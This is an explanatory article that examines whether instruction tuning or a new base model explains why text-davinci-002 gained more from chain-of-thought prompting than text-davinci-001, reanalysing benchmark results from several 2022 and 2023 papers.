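# Does instruction tuning give language models chain-of-thought ability? The text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 comparison

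## The models and prompting methods being compared

In 2022, researchers found that writing out reasoning raised accuracy on several tests far more for OpenAI's language model text-davinci-002 than for its predecessor, text-davinci-001. The newer model may have gained this ability to benefit from written reasoning through instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, or through something else that changed between the two models.

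OpenAI offered both models only through its API, a paid interface that takes text from customers and returns text. Outsiders could measure the models' behavior but could not inspect the weights or the training data. Most of what they know about the training comes from a few short disclosures, some made after the experiments.

### Base models and instruction tuning

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. GPT-3 is a base model that OpenAI trained on a large body of internet text. Its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, was called davinci on the API. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so when given a question, it may write an answer, then another question and its answer. Because of this, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, had to cut off the untuned models' output wherever a new "Q:" appeared.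 They did not need to do this with OpenAI's tuned models.

Instruction tuning is further training that makes a base model follow requests. It can use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own answers, or both. Two research projects from 2021, FLAN and T0, created their training examples by adding written instructions to existing language-processing datasets. OpenAI instead hired people to write and judge answers to the kinds of prompts its customers submitted.

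Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described OpenAI's procedure, which has three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts. They had made up most of these prompts themselves, and the rest came from users of OpenAI's web Playground. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.
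2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each prompt in a second set of about 33,000. From the rankings a separate reward model learned to assign a number r(x, y) to any answer y to a prompt x.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to prompts from a third set of about 31,000, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifted the weights towards answers with higher scores.

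The reward model is trained on pairs of answers taken from each ranking. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Where a labeler preferred answer a to answer b, training reduces −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where r(x, a) is the reward for answer a to prompt x and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The difference between two rewards therefore represents the log odds that a labeler will prefer the first answer. In the third step, Ouyang and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting from its supervised starting point, so that it would not overfit to the reward model's mistakes. They mixed in updates on GPT-3's original training text because PPO alone had lowered scores on some public tests.

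This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains a model against a reward model fitted to human preferences. Little in the data seems designed to teach reasoning. Of the customer prompts that the contractors sorted by use, 45.6% asked the model to generate text and 12.4% were open questions, and no category covered mathematics. Kojima and colleagues took the published details as confirmation that OpenAI had not designed the data for multi-step reasoning.

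FeedME, the method that matters most here, is OpenAI's name for supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on "model samples rated 7/7 by human labelers on an overall ...". People score model-written answers from 1 to 7, and OpenAI keeps only those with top marks for the new model to imitate. FeedME uses no reward model, and the new model never learns from its own bad answers because low-scoring samples are discarded. The training is imitation of a fixed set of texts, though the filtering could be called a crude form of reinforcement learning because human scores decide what goes into that set. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, which leaves open whether some of those models had gone through RLHF.

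### Prompting for a chain of thought

A chain of thought (CoT) is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. Standard few-shot prompting gives the model some questions with their answers, then a new question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained chains of thought with few-shot CoT, which adds to each example the steps that lead to its answer.

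"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" illustrates the method with a problem about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt first gives a solved example about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. When the example gives only its answer, 11, the model incorrectly answers 27 to the apple problem. When the example also shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

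Zero-shot CoT, which Kojima and colleagues introduced, does without examples and uses only a cue such as "Let's think step by step". Here is the apple problem in all four formats:

| Format | What comes before the apple problem | What comes after it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct few-shot | The tennis-ball problem with its answer, 11 | Nothing except the "A:" that opens an answer |
| Few-shot CoT | The tennis-ball problem with its steps (2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 11) and then its answer | Nothing except the "A:" that opens an answer |
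| Direct zero-shot | Nothing | "The answer (arabic numerals) is" |
| Zero-shot CoT | Nothing | "Let's think step by step." |

The table shows one example for the few-shot formats. For most of their arithmetic tests Wei and colleagues used eight.

Few-shot examples also show the model how to finish, since each ends with a phrase like "The answer is 11". Without examples, the model may end its reasoning in any form, which makes the answer hard for a marking program to find. Kojima and colleagues therefore prompt the model twice. They first send the question with the step-by-step cue, and the model writes its reasoning. They then send back the question, the cue and the reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes. A short program takes the first number in the completion as the answer, or the first capital letter if the question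 is multiple choice. For example, if the model writes "probably 375 and 376", the program records 375.

The measure that allows a comparison between models is the CoT gain:

CoT gain = accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting − accuracy with the matching direct-answer prompt

CoT gain is measured in percentage points, so a model that solves 20% of problems directly and 50% with written reasoning has a gain of 30 points. The "matching" direct prompt is few-shot for few-shot CoT and zero-shot for zero-shot CoT. The choice of direct prompt can greatly affect the gain. In Kojima and colleagues' tests on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, text-davinci-002's direct zero-shot score was 12.7% with one closing phrase and 54.3% with another, a difference large enough to turn a large gain into a slight loss.

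A CoT gain is also an imperfect measure of reasoning ability. A small gain may mean that a model reasons badly when it writes out its steps, or that it already did well without them. In the zero-shot format, it may also mean that the model doesn't treat the cue as a request for reasoning. Instruction tuning could plausibly change that without making the model any better at arithmetic, so zero-shot and few-shot gains may have different causes.

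### The lineage of the models

OpenAI described these models most fully on a documentation page titled "Model index for researchers". It published the page in late 2022, after most of the experiments at issue, and has since removed it, though an archived copy and many quotations survive. The page lists FeedME as the training method for both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, and PPO with a reward model as the method for text-davinci-003. It also describes text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model based on code-davinci-002, a base model that OpenAI had offered mainly for writing code.

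The table below combines the index with other records. "Disclosed" marks what OpenAI published or announced, and "inferred" marks what outsiders have worked out. Data cutoffs labeled "Microsoft" come from *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, Microsoft's list of the versions it hosted on its cloud.

| Model | Release | Base model | Tuning method | Data cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | June 2020, with the API (disclosed) | Is itself a base model, GPT-3 (disclosed) | None (disclosed) | October 2019 (Microsoft) |
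| text-davinci-001 | By January 2022 (inferred) | GPT-3, presumably davinci (inferred) | FeedME (disclosed) | October 2019 (disclosed) |
| code-davinci-002 | By 2022 (inferred) | Is itself a base model (disclosed) | None (disclosed) | June 2021 (Microsoft) |
| text-davinci-002 | By April 2022 (inferred) | code-davinci-002 (disclosed) | FeedME (disclosed) | June 2021 (disclosed) |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 (disclosed) | Presumably code-davinci-002 (inferred) | Reinforcement learning with PPO (disclosed) | June 2021 (Microsoft) |

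Several of these entries are less certain than they look in a table. The January 2022 date is based on OpenAI's announcement that its instruction-following models had become the API's default, and the April date is based on when Kojima and colleagues began their experiments on the GPT-3 series. OpenAI called text-davinci-003 an improvement on text-davinci-002, which suggests, but does not state, that the two share a base model. Microsoft groups code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 together as GPT-3.5 and puts text-davinci-001 under GPT-3.

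The two most important rows, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, have different base models but were both tuned with FeedME, so the use of FeedME cannot explain the gap between them. Different tuning data could still explain it, since OpenAI warned in the index that models with the same training method might have learned from different data. The change of base model also suggests a rival explanation, that training on code made the difference.

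### Why many people thought text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model

For most of 2022, people commonly mistook text-davinci-002 for a product of RLHF. OpenAI's own writing made this an easy mistake.

Ouyang and colleagues used the name InstructGPT for models trained in two different ways. After describing their three-step RLHF process, which ends in PPO, they wrote: "We call the resulting models *InstructGPT*." In a footnote on the same page, they also applied the name to earlier models on the API "which were trained only using demonstration data", that is, with supervised fine-tuning alone.

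OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022) named RLHF as the core technique behind InstructGPT and reported that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on its API. A footnote explained that the API models were updated versions, trained using the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method" that OpenAI promised to describe in a later publication. Anyone who skipped the footnote would conclude that customers were using the RLHF models from the paper. OpenAI later named the other method and described it in one line in its index. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by Scale AI, which supplied OpenAI with human feedback, likewise attributes text-davinci-002 to supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly scored samples, and text-davinci-003 to "true" RLHF.

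Researchers who used these models in 2022 had to guess what they were, and some said so. Wei and colleagues wrote that text-davinci-002 and three smaller models "presumably" corresponded to the InstructGPT models of Ouyang and colleagues. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, used the name InstructGPT only for text-davinci-001. They knew of no publication or blog post that explained how text-davinci-002 differed from it, apart from new editing and insertion features that could not account for their results. They hesitated to draw scientific conclusions from a model they knew so little about. In papers from that year, "InstructGPT" can therefore mean text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 or the PPO models of Ouyang and colleagues, and readers have to check which.

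Kojima and colleagues gave a more definite account in a footnote citing OpenAI's documentation. They stated that text-davinci-002 and the 001 models differ in their fine-tuning data, which OpenAI had collected from the API up to June 2021 for text-davinci-002 and up to October 2019 for the 001 models. The October 2019 date cannot be right for fine-tuning data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, the API only opened in June 2020, and OpenAI took its customer prompts from users of a model it had deployed in January 2021. Microsoft gives October 2019 as the cutoff for davinci, a base model with no fine-tuning data. The dates almost certainly refer to the models' pretraining text.

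On that reading, the footnote contains an overlooked clue. If text-davinci-002 was pretrained on text from as late as June 2021, it was not simply GPT-3 with newer tuning. But OpenAI had not yet publicly used the name GPT-3.5, and given the information available in spring 2022, it was natural to assume one base model with two rounds of instruction tuning. Under that assumption, any difference in CoT gain would have to come from the tuning.

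### The withdrawal of the models

Nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the comparison. OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would retire its older completion models, and it took davinci, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 offline on 4 January 2024. One customer reported losing access in a post on the company's forum, *Old models are already gone*. Existing customers on Microsoft's cloud had a few more months. Microsoft first set the retirement for 5 July 2024 and later moved it to 14 June.

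OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's log of retired models, lists two shutdown dates for code-davinci-002: 23 March 2023 in a list of coding models and 4 January 2024 in a list of base models. The dates probably differ because OpenAI made an exception for researchers. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports that, in response to criticism of the March shutdown, the company let researchers apply for continued access for a limited, unspecified period.

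OpenAI recommended a confusingly named model, davinci-002, as the replacement for davinci. It is a later base model with no instruction tuning and a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. It is neither text-davinci-002 nor the base model from which OpenAI made text-davinci-002. OpenAI scheduled davinci-002 to shut down on 28 September 2026, and by November it was no longer on OpenAI's list of models awaiting retirement.

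## What the 2022 experiments measured

In 2022, three research groups each compared davinci, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on reasoning tests. Ye and Durrett had the models answer questions about short texts, Kojima and colleagues gave them arithmetic problems, and Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, had them write logical proofs. Text-davinci-002 had the highest accuracy in every comparison. It also gained the most from writing out its reasoning on some tests and prompts, but on one test its gain was no larger than davinci's.

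### Questions about short texts

Ye and Durrett also tested a fourth model, OPT, a 175-billion-parameter base model from Meta. They gave each model 250 questions from each of three datasets.

SYNTH is a set of artificial puzzles. One puzzle has eight statements, including that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle. The question is who hangs out with a student, and the answer is Mary. The other six statements are distractors. For example, Christopher agrees with a student, and James hangs out with a plumber.

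Each ADVHOTPOT question comes with four paragraphs. The model needs facts from two of them to answer, and the other two are decoys. Ye and Durrett chose a balance of questions that text-davinci-001 had answered correctly and incorrectly, which partly explains why this model scores close to 50%.

In E-SNLI, the model classifies whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. If the premise is that a woman in a wheelchair is following a toddler, and the hypothesis is that she is the toddler's grandmother, the answer is "neither", because she may or may not be.

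Ye and Durrett used three kinds of few-shot prompt: direct, "explain-then-predict" (another name for few-shot CoT), and "predict-then-explain", in which the explanation comes after the answer. Each prompt held roughly as many examples as would fit, which was 16 for SYNTH, 6 for ADVHOTPOT and 32 for E-SNLI. Because results vary with the choice of examples, they averaged over five random sets for text-davinci-001, the strongest model available during most of their work, and three for each of the other models.

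The table below gives average accuracy in percent, first with direct prompting and then with the explanation before the answer. The CoT gain is in brackets.

| Model | SYNTH | ADVHOTPOT | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 → 29.6 (−10.9) | 49.7 → 52.6 (+2.9) | 44.0 → 39.3 (−4.7) |
| davinci | 49.5 → 47.1 (−2.4) | 49.1 → 54.1 (+5.0) | 43.3 → 40.4 (−2.9) |
| text-davinci-001 | 54.8 → 58.5 (+3.7) | 53.2 → 58.2 (+5.0) | 56.8 → 41.8 (−15.0) |
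| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 → 86.9 (+14.9) | 77.7 → 82.4 (+4.7) | 69.1 → 75.6 (+6.5) |

These numbers come from the paper's results table. The paper's text mixes some of them up. It describes text-davinci-001 as improving from 56.8% to 59.4% on ADVHOTPOT, but those are E-SNLI scores, and the second is for explanations given after the answer.

The models differ most clearly on SYNTH. When text-davinci-002 explained before answering, its error rate on the puzzles fell from 28.0% to 13.1%. Explaining first changed little for davinci and text-davinci-001, and it made OPT much worse.

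On ADVHOTPOT, the three OpenAI models gained almost equally from explanations, with 5.0 points each for davinci and text-davinci-001 and 4.7 for text-davinci-002. Ye and Durrett wrote that text-davinci-002 "greatly benefits from explanations in the prompt across all three tasks", which is too strong for this task, since they called similar gains in the other models small to moderate. Their claim has some support, because text-davinci-002 started with fewer errors and explanations eliminated about a fifth of them, compared with about a tenth for the other two models. But this advantage is still much smaller than the one on SYNTH.

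On E-SNLI, compared with direct prompting, explanations lowered text-davinci-001's accuracy by 15.0 points and raised text-davinci-002's by 6.5, a gap of 21.5 points. The loss is hard to attribute to an unlucky choice of examples, because the standard deviations across the five sets were only 2.0 points for direct prompting and 2.5 with explanations. The gain is much less certain, because text-davinci-002's accuracy with explanations had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across just three sets. The E-SNLI results are therefore better evidence that explanations hurt text-davinci-001 than that they help text-davinci-002. Most of the evidence for a large benefit to text-davinci-002 comes from SYNTH.

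### Explanations placed after the answer

Few-shot CoT could raise accuracy in two ways. The model may answer better because it has just written out its reasoning, or the explanations in the examples may make the task clearer to it. The predict-then-explain prompt helps separate these effects. Its examples still contain explanations, but the model answers before writing its own, so what it writes cannot affect the answer.

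On SYNTH, text-davinci-002 scored 72.0% with the direct prompt, 81.1% when it explained afterwards and 86.9% when it explained first. The gain of 14.9 points therefore divides as follows:

- 81.1 − 72.0 = 9.1 points from having explanations in the examples
- 86.9 − 81.1 = 5.8 points from writing the explanation before the answer

About three-fifths of the most impressive gain in the study appeared without any reasoning that could have influenced the answer. Perhaps the example explanations helped by pointing to the two statements that settle each puzzle. Other tasks may not show a similar gain. When Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer with two Google models, LaMDA and PaLM, accuracy was about the same as with direct prompting.

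The table below shows the results of the same subtraction for every model and dataset. The first number in each cell is the change from adding explanations after the answers, and the second is the further change from moving the explanations before the answers.

| Model | SYNTH | ADVHOTPOT | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | −0.3, then −10.6 | −6.4, then +9.3 | −0.6, then −4.1 |
| davinci | +1.8, then −4.2 | −0.4, then +5.4 | +5.4, then −8.3 |
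| text-davinci-001 | −1.2, then +4.9 | −1.7, then +6.7 | +2.6, then −17.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | +9.1, then +5.8 | −0.5, then +5.2 | +0.3, then +6.2 |

Moving the explanation in front of the answer helped text-davinci-001 about as much as text-davinci-002 on SYNTH (4.9 and 5.8 points) and on ADVHOTPOT (6.7 and 5.2). E-SNLI was the only dataset where the effect differed much between the two models.

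This division is rough because it assumes that the examples teach a model equally well in both formats, and because many of the differences are no larger than the variation between example sets. Still, it weakens the natural interpretation of the SYNTH result, that text-davinci-002, unlike text-davinci-001, could reason its way to an answer.

### Arithmetic with and without worked examples

Kojima and colleagues compared the three OpenAI models on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems. In one, Adam buys 13 tickets at a fair for 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel. The question is how much he spent on the ride. He used 13 − 4 = 9 tickets, so he spent 9 × 9 = 81 dollars.

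Unlike Ye and Durrett, they tested zero-shot as well as few-shot prompts. Accuracies are in percent and gains in percentage points.

| Model | Direct zero-shot | Zero-shot CoT | Gain | Direct few-shot | Few-shot CoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.7 | 8.1 | 44.3 | 36.2 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 39.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 | 22.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 61.0 | 33.7 | 93.0 | 59.3 |

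All three models gained a lot, including the untuned davinci, whereas davinci's best gain in Ye and Durrett's tests was 5.0 points. They thought the kind of task was responsible, because earlier successes with written reasoning had mostly come from tasks that resemble running a program, such as adding numbers, while their own tasks depended on reading a text. So GPT-3 could benefit from a chain of thought on arithmetic even before any tuning.

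Between davinci and text-davinci-001, zero-shot accuracy with the step-by-step cue rose from 19.0% to 47.8%, but few-shot accuracy with worked examples fell from 44.3% to 36.8%. If tuning had made the model better at working through arithmetic, both would probably have risen. The split makes more sense if tuning mainly made the model more likely to treat the cue as a request, since worked examples get a model to write out steps without one.

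That explanation does not fit text-davinci-002. Given the same worked examples, its accuracy was 56.2 points higher than text-davinci-001's, so the changes between the two models did more than make the model responsive to a cue.

text-davinci-001 is also the only one of the three that did worse with eight worked examples than with the bare cue, by 11.0 points. The examples beat the cue by 25.3 points for davinci and by 14.3 for text-davinci-002.

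The fall of 7.5 points could be partly chance, because Kojima and colleagues ran each few-shot test only once, with a fixed seed. For text-davinci-002 they also split the eight examples into two groups of four and got 89.2% and 90.5%, so the choice of examples had little effect on that model's score. It could affect a weaker model more. In Ye and Durrett's experiments, the standard deviation between example sets ranged from 0.5 to 7.8 points. The rise of 28.8 points in the zero-shot column is too large to dismiss as chance.

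The zero-shot comparison is also biased toward text-davinci-002. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen phrases on that model, and "Let's think step by step" gave the highest accuracy, 78.7%. The shorter "Let's think" gave 57.5%. The table therefore shows text-davinci-002 with the best phrase they found for it, while a different phrase might have worked better for davinci or text-davinci-001.

Size also mattered, and instruction tuning produced no meaningful CoT gain in two smaller models. text-curie-001, a tuned model with about 6.7 billion parameters, solved 4.3% of the problems directly and 3.3% with the cue. With worked examples, it solved 4.8% directly and 3.8% with reasoning. T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, went from 2.8% to 3.2% with the cue.

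Kojima and colleagues described zero-shot CoT as "orthogonal to instruction tuning" because it improved accuracy in both tuned and untuned models. Their results support this for large models, where accuracy rose with or without tuning. But the gain was two and a half times as large for text-davinci-001 as for davinci, so the results do not show that the size of the gain is independent of tuning.

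text-davinci-002 also gains unusually much on MultiArith. In the final version of their paper, Wei and colleagues report few-shot results for this model on other sets of word problems. It gained 31.3 points on GSM8K, whose problems are harder and take several steps, but only 3.2 on SVAMP and 1.0 on ASDiv, where it already solved most problems directly. In Kojima and colleagues' zero-shot tests, it lost 2.6 points on AddSub, which consists of easy sums, and 4.2 on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life. A comparison of all three models on one of those tests might have found no difference in gain.

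### Whether the written steps were sound

All three groups examined the models' reasoning steps, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning or a wrong answer through reasoning that is nearly right.

For SYNTH, Ye and Durrett used a program to check whether each explanation was factual, meaning that both of its sentences matched statements in the puzzle. The program also checked whether the explanation was consistent, meaning that it implied the model's answer. The results below are for explanations given before the answer, with a single set of examples.

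| Model | Accuracy (%) | Factual explanations (%) | Consistent explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 30.0 | 77.2 | 47.2 |
| davinci | 46.8 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| text-davinci-001 | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 |

Ye and Durrett took the rise from 59.2% to 72.8% to 91.6% as a sign that instruction tuning makes explanations more factual. The increase from davinci to text-davinci-001 is consistent with this. But OPT, which had no instruction tuning, gave factual explanations more often than text-davinci-001 did.

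OPT's low accuracy also shows that a factual explanation can be of little use. In the puzzle about who hangs out with a student, the explanation "Kevin is a student and Christopher agrees with Kevin" would be factual, since both statements are in the text, but it wouldn't help answer the question. Unlike the other models, text-davinci-002 did well on both measures.

Saparov and He built problems that a program could translate into formal logic, which made a stricter check possible. In a simple problem, the premises are that every cat is a carnivore, that no carnivore is herbivorous and that Fae is a cat, and the model has to determine whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. It has to write the proof one step at a time: Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is not herbivorous. Most problems replace the real categories with invented ones such as "wumpus" or scramble them, so that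 the model cannot just recall the answer. A proof counts as correct if its steps lead from the given statements to the conclusion.

In September 2022, Saparov and He gave the models eight solved problems in each prompt and tested them on 400 new ones in each setting. text-davinci-002 was the only model to do better than chance. davinci did about as well as text-davinci-001 or slightly better, which agrees with the few-shot CoT scores on MultiArith. Saparov and He always asked for a proof, so their results compare the models' accuracy with written reasoning but don't measure how much CoT improves it.

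Saparov and He could not determine why text-davinci-002 was so much better than text-davinci-001. They suggested that its ability to accept about twice as much text might be one reason. This seems unlikely to explain much of the difference, because only four of the 400 three-step problems with invented categories exceeded the older models' limit of 2,049 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and they left those four out. They also shared the common belief that text-davinci-002 was GPT-3 with RLHF, so a different base model would not have been an obvious explanation.

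Even text-davinci-002's accuracy fell to chance on five-step problems with the statements in an unhelpful order. In the five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of its individual steps followed strictly from what came before, but it had trouble choosing among valid steps. In one problem, it had to decide whether Alex is hot. It correctly derived that Alex is a dumpus, and one of the given statements was that no dumpus is hot. Instead of using that statement, it derived that Alex is a vumpus and never returned to the correct proof.

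Kojima and colleagues read 50 of text-davinci-002's correct MultiArith answers for each chain-of-thought format. The reasoning was correct in 94% of the zero-shot answers and 98% of the few-shot answers, so very little of the model's high accuracy on that test can have come from lucky guesses.

### Which GPT-3 the chain-of-thought paper tested

Wei and colleagues' paper is often cited for the claim that GPT-3 benefits from few-shot CoT, but different versions of the paper base that claim on different models.

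The first version of "Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", from January 2022, used LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, for its main experiments. An appendix on robustness repeats two of the tests, MultiArith and GSM8K, on a model labeled "GPT-3 davinci" and shows the results in a bar chart. It reports that the two models' scores were not identical on every task, but that few-shot chain-of-thought prompting still beat direct prompting by a large margin with both models.

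Taken literally, "GPT-3 davinci" means the base model, and later figures support this reading. Kojima and colleagues used the same eight examples and found that davinci went from 8.1% to 44.3% on MultiArith. In the final version of Wei and colleagues' paper, LaMDA went from 7.6% to 44.9%, which is almost identical. Text-davinci-001 would have been a poorer match, since it went from 14.0% to 36.8%.

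A footnote in the first version compares davinci with a tuned model on a different task, joining the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Elon Musk" gives "nk". With few-shot CoT, davinci solved 28.4% of these, a model called "text-davinci" solved 55.8%, and LaMDA solved 77.7%. Given the date, "text-davinci" was probably text-davinci-001 or a similar model. If so, the tuned model did much better than davinci on this task but worse on MultiArith, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the fall of 7.5 points.

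The final version replaces davinci with four other OpenAI models. The three smaller ones, text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, belong to the 001 series. The largest is text-davinci-002, probably chosen because it was the strongest model available by then. The "GPT-3" results in the two versions come from models that differ in both their base and their tuning.

Mixing model series also affects the paper's apparent findings about size. On GSM8K, few-shot CoT lowered text-curie-001's accuracy from 4.0% to 2.4% and raised text-davinci-002's from 15.6% to 46.9%. Part of this jump comes from the switch to a newer series, but on a plot against parameter count it looks like an ability that emerges somewhere between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

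Kojima and colleagues drew their main chart from the same mixture of models, but they also tested text-davinci-001, so their MultiArith results show the effects of model size and series separately. With few-shot CoT, text-curie-001 solved 3.8% of the problems, text-davinci-001 solved 36.8% and text-davinci-002 solved 93.0%. Of the total rise of 89.2 points, 33.0 came with the larger size and 56.2 with the change from 001 to 002. The change of series therefore mattered more than size on this test, but size also mattered, as it did for LaMDA and PaLM, where the series did not change.

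### The step from davinci to text-davinci-001

The comparison between davinci and text-davinci-001 comes closest to isolating the effect of tuning, because OpenAI presumably made text-davinci-001 from davinci. The table below shows how much the CoT gain changed, in percentage points, from davinci to text-davinci-001 and from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002.

| Test | davinci to text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 |
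|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, few-shot | +6.1 | +11.2 |
| ADVHOTPOT, few-shot | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| E-SNLI, few-shot | −12.1 | +21.5 |
| MultiArith, few-shot | −13.4 | +36.5 |
| MultiArith, zero-shot | +24.1 | +21.2 |

Ye and Durrett compared GPT-3 with text-davinci-001 and concluded from the first three rows that the move to the Instruct series is "*not* sufficient to explain the difference" that text-davinci-002 showed. Text-davinci-001 also had instruction tuning, but it did not show the large gains. The few-shot row for MultiArith, from a different group and a different kind of task, supports the same conclusion.

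Ye and Durrett's conclusion leaves open that OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 on better data, or that the same tuning does more for a better base model. They also ran no zero-shot tests, where the results differ. On MultiArith, the zero-shot gain grew by 45.3 points between davinci and text-davinci-002, and 24.1 of those points had already appeared in text-davinci-001. From zero-shot prompts alone, it would be reasonable to credit instruction tuning with about half of the improvement, but the MultiArith results with worked examples don't support crediting it with any.

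## The view that instruction tuning supplies the ability

Not every kind of instruction tuning is enough to teach a model to reason in writing. OpenAI had instruction-tuned text-davinci-001, but the model still gained less than davinci from worked examples on MultiArith. That result is consistent with a narrower claim that tuning supplies the ability when the tuning data contain written reasoning. Researchers have tested this claim by tuning known base models on data they chose themselves.

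### What written reasoning in the data could teach

In tuning data of this kind, each example answer consists of some reasoning steps, r, followed by a final answer, a. For a question x and the full text y = [r; a], Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, define the training as reducing

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t, π is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over the whole text. Since the final answer comes last, the model learns to predict it from a text that already contains the steps.

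Training on examples of written reasoning could teach a base model when to reason. Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *The CoT Collection*, added "Let's think step by step" to their training examples and used the same phrase in their tests, so it reliably signaled that reasoning should follow. The training examples also show what the steps look like and how to end. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, put an arrow between the reasoning and the answer in every training example, and a stop marker after the answer. Worked examples in a prompt can show a model the same things, but only for that prompt.

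Tuning on data with little reasoning may instead teach a model to answer directly. Flan-T5 is a family of small Google models tuned on a large set of tasks, nearly all with direct answers. Kim, Joo and colleagues found that these models often wrote no reasoning even after the step-by-step cue, so they had to force the models to produce at least eight tokens of it.

### Flan-PaLM and its reasoning data

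Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) made the best-known case for reasoning data in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*. They tuned Google's base model PaLM, which has up to 540 billion parameters, on 1,836 tasks to make Flan-PaLM. Only nine of the tasks had written reasoning in their answers. These include GSM8K, StrategyQA and E-SNLI, along with datasets on algebra, science and common sense.

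Flan-T5 was also trained on the same data, and its result was more surprising because small models had until then gained almost nothing from a chain of thought. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) summarise the lesson in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* as "CoT can be unlocked if CoT data is included", but add that the small models still did worse than large ones.

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), a group that included Chung, tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a base model. They tuned it several times from the same starting weights, leaving out a different part of the recipe each time. The parts they left out were the reasoning data, the balance between data sources, the prompts that contain solved examples, and "input inversion", which turns a task around so that the model receives the answer and writes the question.

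The table shows accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks absent from all the tuning data. Each cell gives the direct score, the score with written reasoning and, in brackets, the CoT gain.

| Tuning data for T5 | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 mixture | 26.2 → 33.9 (+7.7) | 39.3 → 35.2 (−4.1) |
| Without reasoning data | 18.2 → 18.2 (0.0) | 30.0 → 12.0 (−18.0) |
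| Without input inversion | 18.4 → 15.7 (−2.7) | 24.2 → 13.0 (−11.2) |
| Without balanced sources | 15.1 → 13.8 (−1.3) | 24.3 → 15.4 (−8.9) |
| Without few-shot prompts | 27.6 → 18.6 (−9.0) | 30.8 → 23.3 (−7.5) |
| Flan 2021, an older collection | 28.1 → 26.0 (−2.1) | 28.3 → 26.9 (−1.4) |

Accuracy with written reasoning fell by 15.7 points zero-shot and 23.2 points few-shot when Longpre and colleagues removed the reasoning data, but it fell about as far when they removed input inversion or the balancing, neither of which has any obvious connection with reasoning. The model tuned on the Flan 2021 collection, which also has no reasoning datasets, did much better than the one tuned on the 2022 mixture without its reasoning data. Something else about that reduced mixture probably lowered the model's accuracy too.

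A second experiment by Longpre and colleagues better isolates the effect of the reasoning data. They gave every data source equal weight, then left out one source at a time and tested the models on a group of chain-of-thought tasks. With all sources, the score was 41.4. Leaving out the reasoning data lowered it to 29.1, whereas leaving out any other source gave between 38.6 and 43.4. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, hardly moved (47.3 and 46.8). However, Longpre and colleagues don't count the chain-of-thought tasks as held out from tuning, so the models may have been trained on very similar problems.

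Both experiments are still much better evidence than the comparison of text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002. Every run used the same base model, the researchers published the data, and they knew what they had removed.

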